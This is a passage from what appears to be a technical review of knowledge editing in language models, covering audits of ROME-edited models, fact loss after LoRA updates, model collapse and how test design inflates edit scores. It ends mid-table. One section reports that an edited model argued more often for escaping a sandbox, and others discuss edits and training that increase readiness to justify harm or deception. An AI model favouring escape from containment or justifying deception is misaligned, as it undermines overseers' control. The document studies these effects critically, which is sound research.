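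The edits worked by the usual scores. The average score for giving the new object rose from 0.36 to 0.98, counting partial credit, and rose as much on paraphrases. Answers about neighbouring subjects averaged 0.80.

Pope and colleagues connect the drift to the edits through Tirana, the capital of Albania. Tajikistan, which also appeared in unrelated answers, was a Soviet republic, and the Kh-58 is a Soviet missile. Such a link is plausible because ROME's formula pushes any subject that receives a sizeable share of the Seyler edit towards Tirana. But that edit scored perfectly on its neighbours, so the usual test did not detect this effect.

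The link is a guess made after seeing the results, and it would explain only some of them. None of the edits mentions Belarus or Estonia, which both appeared in the edited model's answers, and none of the reported themes concerns Brown or Columbia. A direct test would replace Tirana and Tajikistan with, for example, Lisbon and Peru, and check whether the drift changes too.

### How the audit works

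The audit uses three sets of prompts. Persona, from Anthropic, has 135 groups of 1,000 statements, each group about one trait such as agreeableness or a wish for power, and the model has to say whether it would make each statement. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. BOLD has the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences on professions, gender, race, religion and politics, which the model has to finish. The researchers kept the Persona groups and sorted the other prompts by meaning, into 15 groups for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD.

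Both models answer the same prompts in up to 112 tokens. Within each group, some prompts are for finding a difference and the rest are for testing it. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model to the first kind of prompt and describes, in at most 100 words, how the two sets differ. This description is only a hypothesis, because any two small samples of text differ somehow, even if the same model wrote both.

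A second model, Qwen3-Next, then tests the hypothesis on the held-out answers. It reads the hypothesis and one answer, without being told which model wrote it, and gives a score from 0 (certainly the edited model) to 100 (certainly the original). For the ROME edits, the researchers collected 200 scores per hypothesis, 100 for each model's answers.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well these numbers separate the two models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher number than a randomly chosen answer from the edited model, with ties counting as half. Suppose three answers from the original model get 80, 60 and 40, and three from the edited model get 70, 30 and 20. The 80 is higher than all three of the edited model's numbers, and the 60 and the 40 are each higher than two of them. The original model's number is therefore higher in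 seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A middling AUC can come from obvious changes in a few answers or from a faint shift in all of them. For example, if 16 per cent of the edited model's answers were unmistakable and the rest looked exactly like the original's, the AUC would be 0.5 + 0.16/2 = 0.58, but a faint shift in every answer could produce the same figure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* by reporting separately how often a hypothesis applies and how often it then points to the right model. In their test of a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of the prompts.

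Some hypotheses will pass any test by luck. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 135 worthless hypotheses would produce about seven confirmations. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the M hypotheses for a prompt set by p-value, which is the chance of getting so high an AUC from a useless hypothesis, and finds the largest rank i at which

p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i/M

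It confirms the hypothesis at that rank and all those with smaller p-values, which limits the expected proportion of false confirmations to 5 per cent. With 200 numbers per hypothesis, the AUC must reach about 0.64 if only one of 135 hypotheses is confirmed, or about 0.59 if 41 are.

### Planted traits and two other altered models

The researchers tested whether the audit could find a difference they already knew about. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as someone with one of 36 traits, such as narcissism or Hindu belief, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They looked for each trait using only the prompts about the other 35, and did this four times for each trait. In all 144 runs, at least one confirmed hypothesis named the assigned trait. On average, 65 per cent of the prompt groups led to a hypothesis that named it. The figure was only 10 per cent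 for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because Gemini tended to avoid playing that part.

This test was easier than auditing an edit because playing a part changes nearly every answer. The average AUC was 0.94, far above the averages for the ROME edits. This shows that the audit can identify a strong difference, but not how well it identifies subtle ones.

Pope and colleagues also audited two models that other people had altered. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model, a process called distillation. The other was a Llama 2 7B model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The table gives the average number of confirmed hypotheses over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

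| Alteration | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 | Numbers per hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ROME edits | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) | 200 |
| Distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) | 120 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | fewer than 1 (0.58) | 400 |

GPT-5 proposed a difference for each of the 135 Persona groups, and none passed the blinded test, even though Qwen scored twice as many answers per hypothesis as it did for the ROME edits. This result is the best evidence against false alarms. A more direct check is to compare a model with itself. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* does this with a related method and reports a low rate of false alarms.

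On BOLD, the audit did find that the model edited to forget the Harry Potter books left more blanks, wrote more vaguely and got people's roles wrong more often. None of these hypotheses is about Harry Potter, so the edit seems to have weakened the model's recall of unrelated people and organisations.

Distillation was meant to change the model broadly, and it did. The distilled model reasoned step by step, described itself as an AI and rejected harm more consistently. Surprisingly, editing ten facts changed the model's answers on BOLD, where it finishes sentences from Wikipedia, about as detectably. The ROME average of 0.71 even includes weaker hypotheses that could not have passed with only 120 numbers each.

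### What the edited model wrote

The clearest difference, with an AUC of 0.88, came from a group of BOLD prompts about film and television actors. The original model listed their roles and got some dates wrong. The edited model described them as exiles and prisoners and credited them with Nobel and PEN awards. In another group, it invented a Free Expression Award in Prague, described the restaurateur Sirio Maccioni as part of a "Freedom Collection", and recast Oprah Winfrey as a subject of political dissent. The original model was also inaccurate on these prompts, repeated itself, and sometimes wrote nonsense, but it mostly stayed on topic.

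The edited model also turned ordinary prompts into tests. Given a statement about worry or sadness, the original tended to respond with encouragement or a story, while the edited model brought in diagnoses, rating scales and scoring instructions. Pope and colleagues suspect that the question format of the zsRE edits caused this. They may be right, but in the distillation case it was the unedited Llama 3.1 base model that turned prompts into quizzes and assigned people to personality types. The tendency may be common to Llama base models, in which case the edits only made it more frequent.

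The Yes/No version of Persona compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Across the 135 traits, the edits changed the probability of the answer that expresses the trait by only about 0.015 on average, and the size of the change had almost no correlation with the AUC. For neuroticism the change was 0.005, yet Qwen could separate the two models' written answers with an AUC of 0.73, so what a model writes about a statement can change even when its probability of agreeing with the statement barely changes.

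### Whether the edits changed the model's values

The moral drift would be the most worrying of these changes, but it has the weakest support. In GPT-5's summary of the confirmed hypotheses, 40 support the finding about tests and 30 support the political drift. Six support a greater taste for ambition and dominance, and eight support a greater readiness to justify harm or deception. All but one of these come from Persona, where the results were least stable. The number of confirmed Persona hypotheses had a standard deviation of 12 between runs, and it dropped to 9 in a separate experiment with Gemini Flash-Lite in place of Qwen.

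The moral examples also have low AUCs. On prompts about escaping a sandbox (a closed environment for testing an AI), the original model discussed a safety technique. The edited model wrote about imprisonment and freedom, and argued for escape more often. The AUC was 0.58 on these prompts and about chance (0.49) on the other groups. When the researchers reduced the hypothesis to its main claim, the AUC on the sandbox prompts was 0.56, too close to chance to distinguish reliably with 200 numbers.

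Qwen judges each hypothesis as a whole, so a confirmed hypothesis may contain clauses that are false or that didn't help Qwen tell the models apart. The hypothesis about justifying deception also mentions religious and psychological language, and Qwen could have relied on that language alone. In the sandbox example, "imprisonment" might come from the political drift, which put prisoners and exiles in other answers. The edited model would then sound rebellious because its topics had changed, without any separate change in its attitudes.

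Even if the edited model really does endorse harm more often, the cause could be general damage, meaning that the edits made the text worse in every respect and some of the worse text happens to be nasty. According to GPT-5's summary, the edited model looped, contradicted itself and changed the subject far more often. Ten ROME edits are also close to the point where the method starts to fail. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a related Llama model, 73 per cent of edits still held after ten edits and 43 per cent after twenty.

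Harmless training can produce harmful answers too. *Position* (2026) describes a model trained only on unusual aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers to open questions, 54 (5.9 per cent) met the usual criterion for misalignment, a rate comparable to some reported after training on malicious data. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct made it easier to get harmful answers from the model. That result applies less well to base models, which have no safety training to lose.

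*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, showing that ROME edits aimed at a model's moral behaviour can shift its moral judgements well beyond the edited cases. But those edits had moral content, unlike edits to a university or a date of death. General damage combined with the drift towards politics seems a more likely explanation here, though nobody has run the experiment that would settle it.

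That experiment would run the same audit on several control models. One set would receive ten random changes of the same form and size as ROME's, in the same layer. Another would receive ten ROME edits with different, equally neutral objects. If the random changes produced the moral drift just as often, the cause would be general damage. If the original and new ROME edits both produced it but the random changes didn't, the cause would be the method. If only the original ten edits produced it, the cause would be those particular facts.

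The controls should include the corrected ROME code from *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), which found that a single edit with the original code sometimes disables the whole model. They should also score coherence separately from morality, as research on misalignment caused by training now usually does. For example, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) goes further by using matched harmless training runs as controls and measuring lost ability separately.

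Several edited models would be needed in any case, because the three runs all audited the same one. Their agreement shows that the audit is repeatable, but it can't be used to predict how another ten edits would turn out. Other editing methods may do less harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that AlphaEdit and other recent methods have largely reduced side effects. Ren and colleagues found a smaller improvement when they compared texts token by token. After a single edit, 21 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were identical to the original model's with AlphaEdit, against 3 per cent with ROME.

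### What the audit can miss

The results depend on the prompts. With Persona alone, the model that had forgotten Harry Potter would have looked unchanged. The reported differences for the ROME model don't include any of the ten target facts, so an auditor who knew nothing of the edits would learn that something had pushed the model towards Albania, but not that it now placed Abel Seyler's death in Tirana.

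GPT-5 is also likely to miss rare failures. If one answer in a thousand shows a fault, the chance that a sample of 20 answers includes a faulty one is about 2 per cent. Google DeepMind's alternative is an agent that writes its own prompts and follows up anything odd, so it can find differences that a fixed set of prompts never triggers. But it failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman, and Kempf and colleagues missed the same trait with two other methods. All three methods instead found shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such methods are not yet tested well enough to serve as a safety audit on their own.

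Inspecting a model's internal activity might reveal a trait that its answers don't show. But Anthropic warns that one comparison with its own tool can turn up thousands of differences, and somebody then has to find out which ones matter.

The audit by Pope and colleagues requires only answers, but from both the original model and the edited one. It is cheap enough for a check after an edit: testing all 200 hypotheses for the ROME edits cost roughly 20 dollars in fees for the judging models, or about ten cents per hypothesis. But those tests took 40,000 judgements, and a confirmed difference describes a tendency across many answers. The researchers therefore recommend the audit for checks after the fact and not for monitoring a model in use, when people usually need to know whether to trust a particular answer.

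## Which correct facts are lost when another fact is changed

Suppose an edit makes a model give Lyon as the capital of France. Some of its other answers should then change too. For example, it should give the mayor of Lyon when asked for the mayor of the French capital. Most answers should stay the same, including that France uses the euro, that the Louvre is in Paris, and how many people live in Poland.

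Tests of editing methods have mostly covered the changes that should follow from an edit, plus a few facts close to it. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which correct facts a model loses, up to five links away from the changed fact. They found that it more often loses facts whose answers are shared by many other facts. But the measured losses are so high that much of the damage may have little to do with links between facts.

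### The changes that should follow

RippleEdits, the benchmark from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, has six tests. Five of them apply to the French example:

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Lyon is the capital of which country? | France |
| Compositionality I | Who is the mayor of the capital of France? | The mayor of Lyon |
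| Compositionality II | What is the capital of the country where Renault has its headquarters? | Lyon |
| Subject aliasing | What is the capital of the French Republic? | Lyon |
| Relation specificity | What is the currency of France? | The euro, as before |

The sixth, preservation, concerns relations with several right answers. For example, giving someone a new brother should not remove a sister.

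The benchmark counts only edits that succeeded and questions the model could answer before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged only 38 to 66 per cent across the models. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that chain two to four facts. If an edit changes the prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must change too. The original GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of such questions. After being edited with ROME, it gave 88.3 per cent of the edited facts when asked directly but answered only 7.4 per cent of the chained questions. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the latter figure to 19.9 per cent.

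*DeepEdit* (2024) later found that in 998 of the 3,000 cases normally used, edits from other cases made the expected answer wrong. This affects tests that make all the edits at once, but not the 7.4 per cent figure, which comes from editing for one case at a time. The problem persists in newer models. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Qwen3-32B recalled 78 to 98 per cent of the edits made by ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but answered only 12 to 18 per cent of the questions that depended on them.

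One remedy is to edit the consequences as well. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and keeps those that the model also accepts. One rule might be that the First Lady is the president's spouse. The model fills in the names, and the editing method writes the consequences together with the original fact. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalisation from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent, but success on the original edit fell from 99.8 to 90.0 per cent. Some rules don't determine which fact should change. For example, if an edit makes two people siblings, either could take the other's father.

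When an edit changes a fact but not its consequences, the model can contradict itself. In Dong and colleagues' example, it names Donald Trump as president and Jill Biden as First Lady. Each answer sounds fine alone, so only someone who asks both questions will notice the contradiction. Of 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave on RippleEdits after ROME edits, 20.5 per cent repeated the old fact (as in this example), 45 per cent avoided the question with words such as "unknown", and the rest were wrong in some other way.

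RippleEdits also shows how many facts about the edited subject a model loses, because it tests only facts that the model had right. On GPT-2, 37.6 per cent of these survived a ROME edit and 39.1 per cent survived a MEMIT edit. ROME's formula predicts such heavy losses for facts about the same subject. But the benchmark tests only facts within two links of the edit. The paper notes that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, "yet this is not explicitly checked". A wrong figure for Poland would not contradict any answer about Lyon.

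### A graph of 432,562 facts

To study effects on facts further from the edited one, Zhang and colleagues built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. They generated candidate facts with a DeepSeek model and kept those they could confirm in Wikidata. They left out relations such as "has child", which can have several right answers. Two facts are one link apart if they share an entity. For example, "Renault has its headquarters in France" is one link from the fact about the French capital, and "Dacia belongs to Renault" is two.

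A fact counts as popular here if many facts in the graph point to its answer. This measures how famous the answer is, not the whole fact, so the home country of an obscure company counts as popular if that country is the United States. The measure correlates moderately with how often Wikipedia mentions the answer (0.41) and more weakly with page views (0.26).

The researchers tested four open models: Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each update, they changed the object of a true fact to a plausible false one, such as replacing Paris with Lyon, and fine-tuned the model on 650 questions with answers. 150 of the questions taught the false fact in different wordings. The other 500 were meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge, with 400 covering true facts from distant parts of the graph and 100 coming from outside it.

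They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two much narrower matrices. They applied these corrections to two of the matrices in each attention step and trained for up to eight passes through the 650 questions.

At each distance from one to five links, the researchers sampled up to 30 facts and kept those that the model had answered correctly before the update. They then asked the same questions again in the same words. The flip rate at distance d is

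FR(d) = F(d) / C(d)

where C(d) is the number of facts kept and F(d) is the number of those that the model now gets wrong.

Suppose the model knew 20 of the 30 facts at two links and gets 7 of those 20 wrong after the update. The flip rate is 7/20, or 35 per cent. The ten facts it had wrong before don't count, even if the update corrects some of them. If it corrects four, the number of right answers drops only from 20 to 17, so an ordinary accuracy score would show a loss of three facts instead of seven.

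### Which facts flipped

The flip rate was 36 per cent across about 139,000 pairs of an update and a fact. It was 38 per cent for the 2B model, 52 for the 9B, 34 for the 27B and 21 for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues describe the smallest model as the most resistant, but by these totals the largest one lost the smallest share of facts.

The flip rate fell surprisingly little with distance from the changed fact. In a separate set of 30 updates to Qwen3.5-9B, it was 93.9 per cent at one link, 79.6 per cent at two and 74.6 per cent at five. The average was 79.8 per cent, far above the same model's 52 per cent in the larger set, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

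In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare answers, whether the updated fact was popular or rare. The paper also claims that updates to popular facts do more damage elsewhere, but the evidence is weaker. The trend was clear only on Qwen3.5-9B, and it reversed in the set of 30 updates to that model, where the average flip rate was 80.5 per cent after ten updates to popular facts and 85.1 per cent after ten updates to rare ones.

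Confusion between similar names explains few of the lost facts. A model that learns something new about Apple Inc. might make mistakes about Apple Corps, so the researchers scored each pair of names for similarity, from 0 to 1. Where the score was at least 0.8, 63.5 per cent of facts flipped, but fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs were that similar. Where it was below 0.2, 35.1 per cent still flipped. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, similarity was barely correlated with flipping.

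This result rules out spelling as the main cause, but two subjects with quite different names can still be close inside the model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to this closeness, which does not have to match any relation that people would recognise.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the model's attention to the entity named in each question, before and after the update. For questions one link away from the updated fact, attention shifted more after updates to popular facts than to less popular ones in all three models they checked. The shift was 0.42 against 0.19 for Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.14 against 0.10 for Gemma. At greater distances, updates to popular facts didn't always produce the larger shift. LoRA changed the attention weights directly, so some shift was expected, and the measurement doesn't show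 that the shift caused the wrong answers.

### PopAnchor

The proposed remedy, PopAnchor, adds a second goal to the training. On a small set of questions with popular answers, called anchors, the updated model should keep the original model's probabilities. The training minimises

L = L(update) + 0.1 × Σ D(P_original ‖ P_updated)

where L(update) is the usual loss for learning the 650 answers, the sum runs over the anchors, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

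The researchers compared popular anchors with random and rare ones, using 100 anchors each time. They also tested batches of 100 updates from CounterFact and MQuAKE. These are the resulting flip rates, in per cent:

| Updates and model | No anchors | Random | Rare | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single FACTPROP updates, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| 100 from CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 72.1 |
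| 100 from CounterFact, Gemma 4 31B | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 55.7 |
| 100 from MQuAKE, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| 100 from MQuAKE, Gemma 4 31B | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 6.2 |

Popular anchors did best in every row, so they seem a sensible choice for a developer who has to fine-tune anyway. But the update still isn't safe, because even with popular anchors the model lost more than half of the tested facts in three of the five rows. The last row is odd because random anchors should protect a model at least a little, yet Gemma lost almost four times as many facts with them as without them. If chance can move a result that far, we can't conclude much from the smaller differences in the table.

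### How much of the loss follows the links

Each entity in the graph has nearly nine links on average, so five steps could lead to almost 50,000 of the 100,000 entities, even without passing through a hub such as the United States. Facts five links away are therefore close to a sample of the whole graph, and three quarters of them flipped on Qwen3.5-9B. The update may simply have damaged the model's recall in general.

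Zhang and colleagues set aside 50 questions unrelated to the update as a control, and explain that a stable score on them would rule out a general collapse. They don't report the score, so the control can't support their reading yet. The CounterFact results are evidence against that reading. The facts tested there shared no entity with the updates, and without anchors the two models lost 76.5 and 89.9 per cent of them. A batch of 100 updates may do more harm than one, but these results show that a model can lose facts on this scale even when they share no entity with the updates.

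Other kinds of fine-tuning cause much smaller losses. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on facts it didn't know, then tested it on 2,732 facts it had known well. It lost 5 of these after learning one new fact and 409 (15 per cent) after learning ten. They used a stricter count, in which a fact was lost only if the model never gave the right answer in ten attempts. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that further training made models get 6.1 to 16 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the same kind of change in almost 30 combinations of model and training and found mostly low to moderate losses.

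Several features of the FACTPROP recipe could explain the difference. It trains the model on a falsehood that contradicts its earlier training, repeated in 150 wordings. The scoring may also add to the count, because an answer must match an accepted name exactly. If the model began to add a few words to its answers, correct answers would be counted as lost. A control would be to train on the same 650 questions but leave Paris as the capital. Any flips after that would come from the training itself and not from the changed fact.

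The effect of popularity could partly come from lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues point out that a guess which is right before training and wrong afterwards looks like forgetting. If a model answers two-option questions at random both times, half of its initially right answers will be wrong the second time. FACTPROP's questions are open-ended, but a model that doesn't know where a company is from may well say the United States, and it will often be right. Such guesses are counted as known facts with popular answers, and a small disturbance can change them. Zhang and colleagues count a fact as known after one right answer. Pletenev and colleagues asked each question with ten different sets of examples and called a fact well known only if the model was right every time. Applying that rule to FACTPROP would show how much of the popularity effect remains.

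### Lost facts that are only hidden

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation for losses that ignore the links. In their simplified model, every subject's key has a part in common with all the others:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the common part, e is specific to the subject, and α sets how much the keys share. If the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, training shifts the internal states of all old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The model then ranks the new answers above old answers from elsewhere in the vocabulary, although it still stores the old facts.

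In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on many new facts and tracked the CounterFact facts it already knew. They then subtracted the strongest single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size restored none.

FACTPROP's 150 wordings of one false answer could well cause such a push, though the other 500 questions should weaken it. If they do, subtracting one direction should restore many of the flipped facts, and the wrong answers should tend to be facts the model has just learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports this pattern in 54 cases of forgetting, where 68.8 per cent of the answers gave the newest fact. Pletenev and colleagues' model trained on ten facts replaced only 4 per cent of the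 lost facts with an answer from the training. It replaced 29 per cent with one of a few answers it had started to overuse, such as the French town of Alençon, which it gave 9,393 times. Zhang and colleagues don't report which wrong answers their models gave, so neither pattern can be checked against FACTPROP.

### Whether ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do the same

Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA, and they warn that other methods may behave differently. There is good reason to expect this, because ROME's formula limits how much an edit disturbs other keys, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit. The formula also doesn't depend on how many facts share an answer, so it gives no direct reason to expect more damage to popular answers.

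Locate-then-edit methods still lose facts. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts*, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 70 to 76 per cent of questions about neighbouring facts after a batch of MQuAKE edits by ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, compared with 53 per cent after plain fine-tuning. With realistic updates, such as a new chief executive, plain fine-tuning scored 88 per cent and the other three methods scored 76 to 86. The false facts in MQuAKE may therefore explain much of the damage from fine-tuning. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found support for this in a small model trained on artificial data. ROME edits did more harm when they contradicted the model's other knowledge more strongly, but even edits that corrected an error lowered accuracy on unrelated facts.

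The evidence is mixed on whether facts about popular subjects are lost more often, and it does not cover popular answers. On RippleEdits, 38.9 per cent of the other facts about randomly chosen subjects survived a ROME edit to LLaMA, compared with 20.6 per cent for popular subjects. On GPT-NeoX, a larger model, about 51 per cent survived in both groups. The RippleEdits paper concludes that models keep facts about popular subjects more easily, but this conclusion is based on the preservation test, which has only about one question for every two edits.

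Standard benchmarks may also make edits look safer than they are. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) found that these benchmarks mostly test edits to obscure facts, which models have learned only weakly, so the edits may cause fewer side effects.

### Well-known facts after an update

A later update can remove even well-known facts, though it makes sense to trust the original model most on these because it met them many times in training. Studies that tracked only facts the model knew firmly are better evidence for this than FACTPROP, whose popular facts include obscure ones with famous answers. Pletenev and colleagues found that adding ten new facts was enough to make a model lose 15 per cent of the facts it knew firmly, and Kaplan and colleagues saw a similar loss after adding thousands.

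Nobody has yet shown that well-known facts are the most easily lost when a model is edited, but readers can't assume they are safe. A list of questions for monitoring a model should include some about well-known facts.

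## Edits that pass the usual tests and fail in use

Researchers disagree about how well knowledge editing works. The best methods can write thousands of facts into a model with moderate side effects, as measured by the usual scores. But several groups have found that much of the reported success disappears when they negate the question, make many edits in a row or let the edited model answer freely.

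### Results in favour of editing

AlphaEdit, which confines each change to directions that a sample of existing facts hardly uses, has some of the best results. Fang and colleagues used it to write 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for 98.9 per cent of the edits, and for 94.2 per cent of paraphrased prompts. ROME and MEMIT scored 64 and 66 per cent on the original prompts, where chance is 50. On six tests of general language ability, the model kept its original scores through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the older methods, its scores were falling towards zero after 2,000.

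Suresh and Hariharan also got good results on the newer Qwen2.5 3B, where 99.8 per cent of edits succeeded and specificity fell only from 84 to 80 per cent. The protection did not last in their longer runs. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its reading comprehension score from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. A developer who needs a few hundred corrections would stay far below these numbers of edits.

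Editing can also change behaviour that doesn't depend on a single fact. Language models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and publish malware under it. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BOUND to reduce these false recommendations. It finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones, then trains a small LoRA correction for each. The training makes real names more likely and invented ones less likely, and penalises other changes to the model's predictions.

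Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 50 prompts at a time, using prompts that had often produced invented package names. The share of recommended packages that did not exist fell from 44.6 to 9.0 per cent on these prompts, and from 44.2 to 15.3 per cent on prompts kept out of the training. It fell less on other tasks, by about a third in installation commands and by an eighth in generated code.

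A model can also avoid invented packages by recommending none. When the researchers adapted ROME to this task, the share of Llama 3.1's answers containing an invented name fell from 83 to 16 per cent, but the share containing a real one fell from 82 to 1 per cent. With BOUND, the share containing a real package rose from 80 to 85 per cent on average, although a real package may not suit the task. The share of programming problems the models solved on the first attempt changed by between −1.4 and +0.6 percentage points.

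In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited OLMo 7B to stop it from reproducing 634 passages of its training text that it could continue almost word for word. They made at most five small weight changes per passage. When the edited model always chose the most probable token, it still reproduced 14.5 per cent of the passages. When they generated 21 outputs per passage, using several ways of choosing tokens, they recovered 24.5 per cent.

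The edits changed accuracy on general tests by less than 0.4 points. But when the researchers tested other contexts in which the suppressed words were the right continuation, the edited model got wrong 19.3 per cent of the predictions it had previously got right.

### Perplexity and model collapse

Some edits do far more than change a few answers: they leave the model unable to write coherent text, a failure known as model collapse. Researchers detect it with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text written by people. For a text of N tokens,

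perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ))

where P(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives every token of a 1,000-token text a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Suppose an edit makes the model wrong about one fact, and the probability of one token in the text falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. The perplexity rises only to 10.07, because the formula averages over all 1,000 tokens. Even this rise appears only if the text mentions the fact. If the edit instead damages the whole model, so that every token's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 1,000. Perplexity can therefore detect collapse with little compute, but it is almost useless for finding a single false fact.

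Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used this alarm to measure how often a single edit breaks a model. They made each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of the model, measured perplexity on 50 sentences, and counted any result above 1,000 as a collapse. With ROME, 77 edits collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2 7B. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and accuracy on a two-choice test of everyday reasoning fell from 75 to 52 per cent, which is close to guessing.

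Most of the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a single common word as their subject, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada", at the start of the prompt. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the original ROME code computed its keys inconsistently and later comparisons generally use the corrected version from *Rebuilding ROME*.

Making edits one after another remains a problem, and the number of edits alone is a poor guide to the damage. In the same study's test of 107 difficult edits in sequence, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed in fewer than 60. With 107 ordinary edits, the method mattered more. Llama 2's perplexity, initially 37.3, barely changed with ROME but rose to about 100 with MEMIT, roughly 2,200 with fine-tuning and roughly 45,000 with MEND.

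The order of edits can also matter. When Hakimi and colleagues edited OLMo 7B without resetting it between edits, 50 edits raised its perplexity by an average of 1.3, from 16.6. They also applied the same 100 edits in three different orders, and the increase ranged from 1.5 to 107.7. A developer who tests one order can't assume that another will be safe.

### How the design of a test raises the score

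Collapse is easy to notice when the model writes. An edit that fails less visibly can still score high if the test helps the model answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same group, measured this help. The researchers collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They took the ones a model got wrong, edited in the correct answers one at a time, and asked again.

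The usual tests help the edited model in two main ways. The first is teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding words at every step. Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and, for simplicity, each name is one token. If the edited model would begin with "Albert", the test marks that token wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm", from which the model can easily continue with "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The edit scores two thirds. Without teacher forcing, the model would have written "Albert Einstein" and scored zero.

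Teacher forcing can give misleading results. Hakimi and colleagues found that OLMo 7B appeared to have memorised 6,831 passages when tested this way, but it reproduced only 634 of them unaided. The second test also required a closer match, which may explain part of the gap.

The other form of help is a fixed answer length. If the right answer has three tokens, the test scores only the first three tokens of the model's output. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The expected answer was "April 1st", so a test that scores only that part counts the edit as a success.

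Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions, removing the help step by step. The table gives success rates in per cent, and each row includes the changes from the rows above. GRACE and WISE are add-on memories.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
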